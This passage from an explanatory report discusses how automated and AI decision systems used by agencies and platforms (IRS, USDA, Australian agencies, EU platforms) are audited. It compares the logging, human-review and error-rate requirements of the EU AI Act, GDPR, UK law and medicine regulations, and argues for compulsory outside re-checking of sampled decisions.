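All five systems draw on a data warehouse, a central store of copies from other IRS databases. According to its web page, users should not rely on the warehouse in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Auditors should therefore compare a system's inputs with the source systems as well as the warehouse, since checking against the warehouse alone would miss copying errors.

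The IRS agreed with the inspectors' recommendations. In July 2026, it introduced a standard process for checking data quality and promised to complete the impact assessments by November. The White House budget office had given federal agencies until April 2026 to adopt such practices and requires them to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. IRS managers said in July that they were still waiting for Treasury guidance on applying the rules.

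The agency already has some of the evidence it would need to test these selections. An earlier report from the same inspectors recommended using the results of tax examinations to monitor the models that choose returns, according to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*. An examiner who reviews a return finds out whether it was wrong, so the IRS can check the model's choice against that finding. But these results cover only returns that were deliberately selected. The IRS also examines some returns at random for research, and those could show which incorrect returns the models miss.

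### Figures that operators report about themselves

Contracts often require a supplier to report its own performance, as Jenoptik's does in Victoria. The department uses eight indicators for accuracy, three for speed and ten for compliance. One accuracy indicator requires clear, usable images of at least 95 per cent of passing cars.

The department accepts some of Jenoptik's figures without verifying them. The auditors do not say how many of the eight accuracy indicators this affects, and they do not accuse Jenoptik of misreporting.

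Auditors may also miss systems when they rely on self-reported lists. The US Department of Agriculture listed about 84 uses of AI and relied on its offices to report them once a year. Its inspector general warned that this can create "a false sense of security" and leave tools off the list, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommended a process for reviewing and updating the list continually.

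A yearly list can go out of date quickly. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress. ExecutiveGov reported 225 for that December. Some of the increase may come from better counting, since GAO found gaps in the inventory. The 126 included 65 that were too sensitive for public reporting or were research projects, so outsiders may learn little even if the internal list is complete.

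### Do Australian agencies disclose automated decisions?

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes an October 2025 review of the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Reviewers checked whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, if an agency automated decisions.

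| What the reviewers found | Agencies |
|---|---|
| The agency disclosed that it automates decisions | 4 |
| It did not disclose this, but outside sources suggested that it does | 2 |
| No evidence either way | 17 |

IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* treats disclosure by four of 23 agencies as a 17 per cent pass rate. That is too harsh because, as the commissioner's report acknowledges, an agency with authority to automate decisions may not do so. There was some evidence that six agencies did, and four of those disclosed it. The true rate is somewhere between four in 23 and four in six. The reviewers could have narrowed that range by asking the agencies whether they automate decisions, but chose not to.

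The review's other findings are less open to dispute. No agency had published a policy on automated decisions, and even the four that disclosed making such decisions were unclear about how they used them. One regulator stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. That statement can be true if the calculator follows fixed rules and isn't AI, but a person charged the wrong fee would learn nothing useful from it. The commissioner therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automation, including simple calculators.

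### Comparing two reports from the same platform

The European Union requires more of online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or restricts an account must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether the platform used automation. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements to a public database. They also publish summary reports on their moderation, which outsiders can compare with the database.

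In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and cross-checked them against the platforms' own reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. The researchers also found that the database's format didn't fully suit what platforms had to report, so some of the inconsistencies may come from the format rather than carelessness.

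A mismatch shows that at least one of the two accounts is wrong or that they use different definitions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both accounts come from the platform and may repeat the same mistake. The database also omits the posts, so researchers can't judge whether a removal was right. It has no entries for posts that the software wrongly left online, since the platform took no action that would require a statement. An auditor would have to find those by sampling posts inside the platform.

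### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* systems, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act would therefore cover the imagined housing allowance if the office were in the EU. Four of its articles deal directly with records and review.

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life.
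- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system.
- Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation using the system, which must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

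None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and many guides still give that date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

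The mistake is easy to make because the amended Act still contains the sentence "It shall apply from 2 August 2026", as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Exceptions follow that sentence, and one covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain all four articles. Other duties started in August 2026, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

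Some systems may be exempt from the logging duty for much longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A company could therefore keep using an older recruitment system without the logs that a new one would need.

The required logs may also fall short of a full audit trail. Article 12 covers events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't explicitly require a record of every raw output, conversion and later change. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires logs of the input data for searches that led to a match. It doesn't specify this for searches that found nobody, so a checker might have no evidence of missed matches.

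The six-month minimum is also short. Michigan's agency finished its wider review in August 2017, two years after its system stopped making automatic findings. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left for any of those cases by then.

The Act addresses accuracy mainly before use. Article 15 requires suppliers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The organisation using the system must monitor how it works, but the Act does not require it to draw a random sample of its decisions and publish an error rate.

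### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Since the *SCHUFA* ruling, a credit score can itself count as a decision under Article 22.

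The right in Article 22 of the GDPR helps a person who knows about a decision and objects to it. The article does not mention a case-by-case log or an error rate. The GDPR does require organisations to be able to show that they comply, which is a good reason to record both, but it lets them choose how to show it.

The UK loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows significant automated decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO says the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

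The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. A signature would therefore not be enough if the signer had no time to read the case, and an organisation that relied on signatures would need evidence of a real review. The ICO's guidance recommends gathering this evidence by logging every override with the reasons and testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information, but an organisation can comply with the law in other ways.

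### Stricter rules for medicines

Medicine manufacturers have had to keep detailed electronic audit trails for much longer. In the United States, Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations requires secure, computer-generated trails that record the time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change must not hide the earlier version. Companies have to keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the agency inspect and copy it. California's rule on AI-written police reports similarly requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

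Records kept under Part 11 would show who changed a test result, but not how often an AI system gets results wrong. Annex 22, a draft EU guideline for medicine factories, covers error rates. The European Commission published it for consultation in July 2025. Under the draft, manufacturers would set measures such as sensitivity and specificity in advance, test the AI on separate data and make sure it performs at least as well as the process it replaces. To meet that last condition, a manufacturer has to know how often its existing process goes wrong. Many offices that adopt AI have never measured this for their own processes. The draft also excludes generative AI from critical uses.

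The table compares what these rules ask for.

| Rule | Log of cases or changes | Human review | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, for at least six months | Oversight, but not necessarily of each case | Supplier states accuracy, but no sample of real decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | When a person contests certain automated decisions | No |
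| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No | When a person contests a significant automated decision | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Statement for each restriction | Qualified staff supervise complaint decisions | Yes, platforms must report indicators of accuracy and possible error |
| US medicine rules, Part 11 | Yes, for as long as the record | No general duty to review AI outputs | No |
| EU draft guideline, Annex 22 | Yes | Depends on how the factory uses the AI | Yes, in tests before use, with monitoring afterwards |

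The Digital Services Act is the only law in the table that requires operators to publish an error rate for automation in use. Its reporting article doesn't specify how to draw the sample or what to count as an error, so someone still needs to check a platform's figure.

### The case for compulsory outside re-checking

A duty to keep logs preserves evidence but doesn't require anyone to review it. A law could also require an outsider to re-perform a random sample of decisions each year. Operators object to the cost, the risk to privacy and the exposure of trade secrets.

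An audit adds little time per decision for a large operator. At ten minutes a case, 300 reviews take 50 hours, and they give the same upper bound however many decisions the office makes. That is less than a fifth of a second per decision for an office that makes a million decisions a year, but three minutes per decision for one that makes 1,000, which could be more time than the AI saves. Small offices that use the same software could share an audit, but a shared sample might miss a fault in one office's rate table or register.

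The auditor could also build on reviews the operator has already done. If the housing allowance office reviews 2,400 claims a quarter, the auditor could repeat 300 of those reviews, chosen at random. Complete agreement would show that the office's verdicts are wrong in at most about 1 per cent of its reviews. A check of this size can expose careless reviewing, but it can't confirm the office's estimated error rate of 0.3 per cent, because reviewers could still be missing one error in every 100 claims, which would be most of the errors.

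Privacy is a stronger objection, since the people in the sample haven't agreed to let a stranger read their files. An auditor can reduce the intrusion by examining cases on the operator's own system and taking away only the verdicts. The law should set how long operators may keep the evidence available for audits. Otherwise an operator could face the conflict that arose in Victoria, where the department kept images too long and partly blamed an audit request.

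Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse re-performance, because the auditor doesn't need the model's code or internal settings. To check a fine, the auditor needs the photograph, the AI's output and the entry in the register. The model's details may matter later, in finding the cause of an error, and the operator can show them to the auditor in confidence. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that if a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

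Deciding who should pay for audits is harder. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the 12 months before the audit, and its fee can't depend on the result. These rules help, but a company that chooses its auditor can still avoid one with a reputation for strictness. Public audit offices don't depend on the operator for fees, but they have too few staff to re-audit every system each year.

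Legally requiring outside audits and records is easiest to justify where an error can do serious harm and the people affected are unlikely to notice it, as when software closes benefit claims without payment. A person who receives a wrong fine can at least see the photograph and object. For low-stakes systems, it may be enough for the operator to check a random sample itself and publish the method and the counts.

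If a law required only "an annual independent audit", an operator could satisfy it with interviews and a review of documents. To prevent this, the law would have to require a random sample that includes passed-over cases, let the auditor draw the sample, and make the auditor report how many files were missing.
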